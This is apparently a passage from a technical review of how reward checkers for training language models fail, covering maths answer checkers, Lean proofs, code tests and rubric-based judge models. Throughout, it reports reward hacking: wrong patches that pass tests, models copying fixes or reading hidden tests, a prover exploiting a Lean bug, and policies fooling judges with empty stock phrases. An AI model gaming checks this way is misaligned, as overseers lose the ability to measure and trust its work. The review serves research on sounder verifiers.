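Xu and colleagues tried to make the second check use as little compute as possible. They first had a reasoning model answer each of the more than 250,000 problems in the Big-Math collection four times. A common rule-based checker rejected 226,000 of the responses that had a boxed answer. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these rejected responses were correct, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one mistake.

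That figure is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that were rejected. Given about a million responses in total, the false-negative rate is roughly 10%, consistent with the recall that Huang and colleagues measured. It was higher on the hard problems that Xu and colleagues chose for training, where about 20% of all attempts were correct but rejected. Early in training, the checker found no correct attempts in 50% of the groups of eight, so the policy learned nothing from those groups. A more careful grader found no correct attempts in only 35% of the groups.

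Their remedy, TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-weight model that answers "True" or "False" when the rules reject a response. It raised the average score on four tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for one base model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another, and it made training 6% slower. A version that reasoned before answering performed about as well but nearly tripled the training time.

Most of that gain came from one test, which Xu and colleagues had built from questions that rule-based checkers misgrade. Without it, the average gains fall to 0.2 and 1.6 points. The training problems were also ones on which the rules were known to fail, so both choices favoured TinyV. However, the old rule-based checker graded the other three tests and may have rejected some correct answers from the TinyV-trained models. The true benefit probably lies between the average gains with and without the first test.

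A better checker seems to help more when answers are hard to compare. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the choice of checker affected training most on such answers. Many DeepScaleR answers are plain numbers from competitions, which rules check well. A lab that keeps only problems with tidy answers avoids most checker errors, but it also excludes the mathematics whose answers are harder to check. Xu and colleagues found evidence that this hurts performance. A model trained on easily checked problems scored 53% on their hard-to-verify test, while one trained on messier problems with the same rule-based checker scored 59%.

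### When the key is wrong

A checker that compares answers perfectly still gives a wrong verdict if the answer key is wrong. Suppose that seven of eight attempts at a problem are right and the eighth repeats the key's mistake. The checker accepts only the eighth. GRPO then gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each correct attempt −0.38, so the policy learns the mistake.

Problems written by experts also contain errors. FrontierMath is a test of very hard problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI (June 2026) announced an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors can be in a problem's wording as well as its answer, so the 42% isn't a rate of wrong answer keys. But FrontierMath is small and experts wrote every problem, while training sets contain tens or hundreds of thousands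 of problems that nobody has examined so closely.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study that set out to train a model on its own wrong answers. On inspection, 16.4% of the answers marked wrong were correct, because the answer keys were incomplete or the checker had not recognized an equivalent answer. The study also found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of tasks that ask for a database query.

### What a proof checker guarantees

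A formal proof can be checked without an answer key. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the assumptions and earlier results. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement holds, however unusual the proof. An answer checker would pass an attempt at the primes problem that counted 9 as a prime and still reached 77, but Lean would reject it at the line about 9 because the kernel also checks the reasoning.

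The guarantee covers only the formal statement. Someone first has to translate the problem from ordinary language, and the kernel cannot check that translation against the original. For example, "The primes below 20 add up to 77" is easy to translate wrongly. Lean's usual function for a range of numbers leaves out the upper limit, so a translator who writes 19 instead of 20 leaves out the prime 19. The remaining primes add up to 58, so the statement cannot be proved.

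Some familiar symbols also behave unexpectedly in Lean. A number divided by zero is zero, and 2 − 3 is 0 if the numbers are natural numbers. If the translator has declared 1 and 2 as whole numbers, 1/2 is 0 rather than 0.5.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) automatically checked five widely used sets of Lean problems for such faults. The checks produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of these sets, with about 10,000 problems in all. Most are warnings, for example about a division where nothing rules out a zero denominator. In 398 cases the program proved that something was wrong, for instance by finding numbers that contradict the supposed theorem. Half of those cases come from a single set, which introduced statements as axioms, so a model could "prove" a statement by citing it. The totals count different versions of the same problem separately,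 so they don't give an error rate.

Errors in translating a problem into Lean can lower or raise a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers, which are models trained to write formal proofs, on 20 problems with proven defects. Neither solved any of them. After the team corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Other errors make a problem too easy. One combinatorics problem assumed that a word repeats with period *N* and with no smaller period, but the translation counted 0 as a smaller period, and every word has period 0. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and Lean can prove anything from a contradiction. Such a proof is valid but gives no information about the intended problem.

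Judging a translation is hard even for specialists. The audit's lead example of a missing assumption is a linear algebra exercise whose translation omits the condition that a space is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the result needs that condition, but it also holds in infinite dimensions if one accepts the axiom of choice, as Lean's main library does. The translation is therefore true, even though it isn't faithful to the textbook.

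The software around the kernel can fail too. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without producing a proof that the kernel had checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. The Lean community has since fixed it and released a stricter evaluation program, which allows only a short list of axioms.

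### Training on translated problems

Google DeepMind used Lean's proof checks to train AlphaProof, which it announced in July 2024. People had written far too few formal problems for large-scale training, so DeepMind first trained a language model to translate informal problems into Lean (autoformalization). From about a million informal problems, this model produced tens of millions of formal statements. A second model then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement, one step at a time, with Lean checking the steps. Whenever the search succeeded, DeepMind trained the second model on the result, and the stronger model retried the statements it had failed on.

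Bad translations do surprisingly little harm in this loop. Even if a translated statement doesn't match its source, a valid proof of it is still a correct example of proving. If the translation has made the statement false, the model can earn its reward by disproving it. Contradictory assumptions do more harm because they reward the model for looking for contradictions.

Translation errors are no longer tolerable when someone wants the answer to a particular question, so people translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, and for the hardest of them it also trained on variations it had generated.

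Automatic translation has improved since then. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a pipeline by Alexeev that formalised, with little human help, solutions to about ten of the open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had collected. ChatGPT explained each proof, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, translated it into Lean. Aristotle also resolved Erdős's Problem 124 on its own, but the formal statement was weaker than the one Erdős had intended, which nobody had noticed until it found a trivial proof.

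Language models are not yet reliable at catching such faults. On 92 problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its flags were correct. It was much worse at spotting mistranslated statements than ones with missing conditions. A person can use its flags to decide what to read first, but a training loop that dropped every flagged problem would lose many good ones.

Some researchers have also tried to check ordinary answers with Lean, by translating each answer into a formal claim and then looking for a proof. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5% for one such pipeline. Simple answer-matching rules reach 99% in maths, though the comparison is loose because the problems differ.

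## Checking code with tests

A verifier for code usually runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Unlike a Lean proof, this guarantees nothing about untested inputs.

### From a patch to a verdict

Many software tasks come from the history of public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A user reports a problem, called an issue, and a programmer later submits a fix along with tests for it. In SWE-bench, a 2023 collection of such tasks, the model gets the issue and the project's files as they stood before the fix. It must write a patch, which is a set of changes to those files, without seeing the tests.

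Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe the parts of such a task. Grading a patch goes roughly as follows:

1. The grader starts a container, an isolated software environment that holds the project at a fixed commit (a saved version of its code) and the other programs it needs.
2. It applies the model's patch and adds the hidden tests, replacing any of those test files that the model has edited.
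3. It runs the fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and should pass once a patch fixes the issue.
4. It runs the pass-to-pass tests, which cover behaviour that worked before and should still work.
5. If every test passes, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0, although some reward functions give partial credit.

The container has to be isolated from the internet too. One frontier model copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those without access to the site. Some agents also changed software that the tests relied on but that wasn't part of the patch. SWE-Bench Pro V2 therefore blocks network access and grades each patch in a fresh container.

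Before adding a task to a collection, builders usually confirm that the tests fail on the old code and pass with the original programmer's fix, called the reference patch. Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) that this shows only that a model can earn the reward. The tests may still accept wrong patches or reject correct ones.

### Wrong programs that pass

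Suppose that a task asks for a function that adds up all the primes below *n*, and the policy writes this:

```python
def sum_primes(n):
    total = 0
    for k in range(2, n):
        if k in (2, 3, 5) or (k % 2 and k % 3 and k % 5):
            total += k
    return total
```

The function treats a number as prime if it is 2, 3 or 5, or if it isn't divisible by any of them. It passes the task's three tests, which check for 17 at *n* = 10, 77 at *n* = 20 and 129 at *n* = 30. But it counts 49 (7 × 7) as prime, so for *n* = 50 it returns 377 instead of 328. Any test with *n* at 50 or above would have caught the mistake. Without such a test, this program earns the same reward as a correct one every time the policy writes it.

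In 2023, researchers measured how often incorrect programs pass HumanEval's tests by giving the benchmark 80 times as many tests. Gupta and Joshi report that models' pass@k scores fell by up to 19% to 29%. MBPP, another collection of short Python exercises, has the same weakness, with about three tests per exercise. A later extension, MBPP+, has about 105.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared two sets of training runs that used the same 1.5-billion-weight model, 250 exercises and random seeds. One set took its rewards from the original MBPP tests and the other from the larger MBPP+ suite. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But when MBPP+ was used to grade both sets on exercises held back from training, the models trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap.

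The extra tests caught real bugs, even though the gap was small. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger suite and confirmed a real bug in 47.6% of them. The figures for two other model families were 45% and 63%. Many of the remaining failures came from quirks of the test suites, so failing the larger suite doesn't prove a program wrong. Training rewarded the policy for broken code, but the policy didn't get noticeably worse at programming.

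A likely reason is that the bugs had little in common. The untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs, and the share of rewarded mistakes didn't grow during training. A bug that passes three tests on one exercise seldom helps on the next, so there was no general trick to learn. But these models were small and trained for 400 steps, and in other experiments training collapsed when a policy learned to trigger an error reliably.

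Zhang also found a way to locate the weak tests before training that takes little compute. The base model writes 16 solutions to each exercise, and the auditor counts those that pass the original tests but fail the larger suite. These counts predicted which exercises would later reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

### Wrong patches in real projects

Tests for a whole project are much longer than three lines, but they can still miss important errors. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches that pass the tests without fixing the issue. Rajan used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench problems that engineers had screened for faults. Rajan ran each passing patch alongside the reference patch and counted a task as hackable if the two behaved differently on some input.

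With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, an average of 57.8% were hackable over three runs. The tests were identical, so the percentage of hackable tasks is a meaningful description of a test suite only if the attacker is specified.

An earlier version of the audit gave 28.6% for the weaker attacker, and Gupta and Joshi's survey still cites that figure. Rajan lowered it after finding that the attacker had written the correct fix on three of the 14 tasks counted as hackable. For the newer figures, both attackers saw the first 30 lines of the reference patch, which a policy in training would not see. Without those lines, the stronger attacker's rate fell to 32.0%. A patch that behaves differently from the reference may also be valid. If the audit counts only differences on inputs described in the issue, the rates are 8.2% for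 the weaker attacker and 21.8% for the stronger one.

These attackers had been told to cheat. Rajan also examined what models submit when they are trying to solve the task, using attempts that had passed the tests and that other developers had used or released as training data. In the data behind one open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, about 6.9% of 873 patches were wrong fixes that had passed the tests. Some checked for the particular cases in the tests and handled only those. The share was 5.4% in a second collection and 2.3% in a third. Model reviewers made all of these judgments, and the estimate for the first collection ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on which reviewers had to agree.

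Zhang, Xu and colleagues found a much higher rate in SWE-Gym, a training set of about 2,400 tasks from GitHub. Of 1,854 different patches that a 9-billion-weight model wrote and that passed the tests, 26.1% were wrong. Zhang and colleagues counted any case where a patch broke behaviour that both the old code and the reference patch got right, and they confirmed each one by running it. Rajan counted only wrong results on cases that the issue describes. A patch can fix the reported problem and still break something nearby, which tests written for the original fix often don't cover.

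### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also require something that isn't in the task description. If the hidden tests for the primes exercise imported a helper function called `is_prime`, they would reject every solution without a function of that name, including correct ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two tasks whose tests required things the task description left out. One task was to make pylint, a program that checks Python code, show type information in its diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so many valid solutions crashed before the tests began. In the other task, the original fix had dealt with three separate issues, and the tests covered all three, but the model received a description of only one.

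OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The audit covered only problems that o3 found hard, so its 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole set. But it found about 82 faulty problems, which means at least 16% of all 500 are faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole set was faulty.

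Tests of this kind also favour models that remember the original fix, because a remembered solution passes just as a skilful one does. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's history.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with 731 public tasks. In July it published an audit of that set as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer study. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole set was broken and withdrew its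 recommendation.

Most of the faults were overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading instructions, which can all make correct work fail. But the engineers also thought the tests checked too little on 9.4% of the tasks, while the agents reported this for only 4.1%. The agents may have been worse at noticing missing tests than unfair ones.

### Repairing a test suite

Dan and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, repaired SWE-Bench Pro by hand and by machine. They changed 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the set. This share is higher than OpenAI's estimate partly because 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, for example to make a script run the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests. Another 119 repairs mostly added requirements that the tests enforced but the instructions omitted.

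The work took 23 engineers 404 hours, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks flagged in the main review. When an engineer rewrote a flagged task's instruction, a second engineer who had never seen the task had to solve it from the new text alone. The repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The team evaluated 11 systems on the repaired set, and each solved between 87.2% and 99.4% of the tasks.

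The engineers generally didn't write new tests, so they usually discarded tasks whose tests checked too little. They missed some of these tasks. Rajan later used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to look for wrong patches that would pass the tests in a sample of 100 repaired tasks, and found at least one such patch for 23 of them.

A language model would write the missing tests faster, but its tests need checking too. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known wrong patches and then ran each test on the reference patch. The reference patch failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. Typical mistakes were a wrong file path or an expected result that contradicted the documentation. Adding such a test to a training task would replace a false positive with a false negative, because the task would then reject the fix it was based on.

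A second model's predictions of whether each new test would block the wrong patch were too unreliable to replace running the tests. Of the 61 positive predictions that could be checked by running the code, 31 were right. In one run, the model classified seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

Automatic repair worked much better when running the tests determined which ones to keep. Rajan's later version kept a test only if the reference patch passed it and the known wrong patch failed it. This produced usable tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM data. The whole audit of the third collection, which covered 400 attempts, cost $2.51 in model fees. A test that meets both conditions could still reject some other correct patch, since Rajan checked it against only one correct solution. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter rule that also required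 a new test to accept every patch they hadn't identified as wrong.

### Whether repaired tests train better models

In the SWE-Gym audit, Zhang and colleagues had two language models examine every condition in the fail-to-pass tests. If either model flagged a condition as possibly unfair, an agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue, and the team ran the tests on it. By this method, 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. The share was 74% among tasks in their training sample that the base model never solved in eight attempts, and 20% among those it sometimes solved.

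Tasks that the model never solves do little harm, because a group in which every attempt fails doesn't change the weights. Tasks with unfair tests that some attempts pass by luck do more harm, and a developer who drops only the never-solved tasks will leave them in. In one such task, the issue asked for a warning message without giving its wording, but the hidden test required the exact sentence from the original project. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the sentence passed. GRPO then reinforces those two over the other six, even though four of the six failed only the wording test.

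The team trained Qwen3.5-9B on different sets of 512 tasks, three times each, and measured the share of tasks it then solved in projects it hadn't trained on:

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
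| Audited tasks with added tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The audited tasks improved results over the original ones on both test sets, by 2.4 and 2.7 points, with the same number of tasks and matched difficulty. The size of the benefit is uncertain because scores varied by 1 to 4 points between repeated runs. Replacing the never-solved tasks brought no consistent gain. The audit usually removed bad tasks instead of repairing them, but repairs could make a large difference to a single task. Adding one sentence to an issue raised the base model's successes on it from zero to seven out of eight.

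The added tests in the last row, which targeted wrong patches, made no detectable difference. This agrees with Zhang's result on MBPP, but the evidence is weaker. The new tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample. The final evaluation also used tests that accept wrong patches, so a policy that had learned to write fewer wrong patches might not have scored higher. Zhang and colleagues also mention another project, Arctic-SWE, that reported a gain from stronger tests, though from single training runs.

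For small models, fixing unfair tests therefore seems more urgent than fixing weak ones. This may not hold for larger models, because the difference between Rajan's two attackers suggests that a stronger policy would have more ways to exploit weak tests.

### What tests leave out

A patch can pass every test and behave correctly but still be one that maintainers would not want. It might duplicate code, ignore the project's conventions or be hard to change later. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the unit tests, but some make better design choices. All-or-nothing grading gives these solutions the same reward, so it doesn't train the model to prefer the better-designed ones.

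METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this gap by asking four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches written by AI models for three open-source projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR also included human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of those, so METR divided every approval rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

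Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when tests did. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these had poor code quality, but others broke other code or failed to solve the reported problem, and better tests could in principle have caught those faults.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually revises after a reviewer comments. METR also expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better. But a lab that trains on test results still needs another signal, such as human reviewers or judge models, to teach good design.

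### One set of attempts, three scores

Sometimes the result depends less on the tests than on how the grader treats attempts that pass them by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods that the task forbade. In some attempts, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

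The same set of attempts gave very different estimates depending on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as failures also has a drawback, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

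METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of what the model can do. It relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The same choice arises for every attempt in a training run, and a reward function that checks only whether the tests passed counts undetected cheating as success.

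## Judge models, rubrics and self-scoring

Many useful tasks have neither an answer key nor a test suite. For example, a program that compares strings can't tell whether a medical explanation is accurate, complete and clear, the way a doctor can. To train on such tasks, developers often use a judge model, a language model that acts as the verifier. The judge either gives an overall score or grades the response against a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good response. Other methods compute the reward from the policy's own outputs, without a judge.

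### From a rubric to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a rubric into a number with a weighted sum. The judge gives each criterion *j* a verdict *c*ⱼ, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Each criterion also has a weight *w*ⱼ, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

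Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfall" criteria, which a response meets by avoiding a particular mistake, have a weight of 0.9.

One of the training questions describes a man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies four of the rubric's seven criteria to two invented responses. Response A works through the formula, explains the blood results and recommends the full 780 mEq. Response B says only "150 mEq".

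| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dosing formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Interprets the blood results | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 1.3 / 3.0 = 0.43 | 1.0 / 3.0 = 0.33 |

Response A, which has the risky dose, gets the higher reward. If these were the only two attempts in a group, GRPO would give A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, however small the gap between their rewards. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of weighted sums, since a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. One alternative is to group criteria into a single item that counts only if the response meets all of them. If the formula and the dose were one such item, A's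 reward would fall to 0.10, but B's would fall to zero even though its dose is right.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge reads the response and the whole rubric, then combines the criteria into a single score from 1 to 10.

### Gains from rubric rewards

For their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues used OpenAI models to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, based on reference answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Training worked best when the judge used the rubric to give each response a single overall score. Compared with a judge that scored responses without a rubric, this method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise",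 worked less well than rubrics written for each question.

A separate experiment trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
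| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about 8 points to the judge's overall score, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. The judge therefore did better when the task was broken into parts and when it had outside information about the right answer.

GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded HealthBench, so part of the gain there may come from learning what this judge scores highly. The gain was smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which avoids most of this problem because it is multiple choice.

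Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics that take points off a maths solution for unsound steps. Such a rubric could penalise the attempt at the primes problem that counted 9 as a prime and still reached 77. The survey also cites a result in which combining answer checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either reward alone.

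### When the judge misapplies a criterion

A rubric reward can be wrong because the judge credits something the response doesn't contain, or because the rubric leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two faults separately. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. To find the judge's errors, they had a panel of three leading models from different companies grade the same responses with the same rubrics.

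The table shows how often four candidate judges disagreed with the panel's majority before training.

| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly refused | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

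These figures are shares of all verdicts, so the false-positive rates must be higher. All four judges wrongly gave credit more often than they wrongly refused it, the opposite of rule-based answer checkers in maths.

The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in separate runs with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 updates, they calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

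The share of wrong credits can grow just because the policy runs out of real improvements to make. But other evidence shows that training with the weak judge did go wrong. The judge's rewards kept rising after the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 updates and lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The one trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 and was still improving when the run ended.

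The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the response only implied the required claim, or stated it without the reasons or qualifications that the criterion required. In the remaining 29%, the response covered the right topic or a related idea but not the specific point. For example, a judge might count a general discussion of cautious dosing as a recommendation of 150 mEq. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but they were split among the three groups in almost the same proportions.

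Asking three leading models to grade every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those responses without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric. In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's scores. The training reward gave no such warning because it kept rising almost to the end.

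How soon a policy exploits a judge's bias depends on the bias. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge and tracked when the policy began to exploit them. According to Gupta and Joshi, the policy began to exploit six of the eight biases after between 68 and 478 updates and never exploited the other two. An agent that read the training logs flagged all six affected runs.

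### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse response. After the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained policy's responses with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it wasn't.

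The panel also rated the responses on a seven-point scale. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by about one point. Training with a strong judge instead of a weak one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or padded. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence criteria it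 met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The responses grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

This evidence is correlational, and each setting had only one training run. Also, models judged overall quality, not doctors or scientists. But the pattern appeared in all four main runs.

Adding criteria for what to avoid may not be enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that these criteria, which a model had written, were too vague to catch real mistakes. HealthBench may also be a poor test of such criteria, since about three-quarters of its weight is on criteria that reward responses for containing something.

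*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before reinforcement learning starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so the policy never trains against exactly the same rubric twice. This may make patterns in a judge's scoring harder to exploit, but it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks. However, Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which incomplete rubrics lowered a policy's score only gradually, while rubrics with reversed meanings cut it from 23.4 to 2.9.

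### Judges that accept empty responses

Some judge models make much cruder errors than misreading a criterion. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that many judge models accepted responses with no content, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, even though the judge's prompt included the correct answer. Gupta and Joshi report that OpenAI's o1 accepted such responses 6.0% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6%, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and Llama-3-70B 80.6%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe the newest judges.

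The researchers discovered the flaw when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had learned that Qwen2.5-72B would accept a short opening phrase, so it stopped solving the problems. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and about 94% became the same phrase.

Gupta and Joshi describe a similar experiment by Li, Wu and Liu, in which a judge gave only a yes-or-no verdict on maths answers. Five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the policy began to submit empty responses. It settled into this within about 170 updates. All ten runs used the same set-up with different random seeds, so one successful run doesn't show that a judge is safe.

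Training the judge on examples of the problem helps. Zhao and colleagues took only the opening sentence from each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. Judges trained on the combined set accepted almost none of the empty responses in the tests, and their verdicts on ordinary answers still agreed closely with people's. But Zhao and colleagues didn't use these judges to train a policy.

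Li, Wu and Liu tested their repaired judge in training. Over ten runs, the average number of wrongly accepted responses fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses they had seen across two datasets. A new search still found meaningless inputs that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Repeating the repair as new failures appear therefore seems safer than doing it once.

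### Why more judges add little

Taking a vote among several judges to reduce errors works well only if the judges make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

Kohli calculated the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

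effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are unrelated (φ = 0), but as only one if they always err on the same questions (φ = 1). The measured φ was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than 2.6 votes.

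The panel was right on 72.0% of questions and its best member on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel was right on 77.7% and its best member on 84.2%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% on the first dataset. All nine actual judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. Reasonable people may differ on some of these, because Kohli deliberately included many questions that had divided the 100 people. But a separate test, in which the judges chose the better of two responses, also gave about two effective votes.

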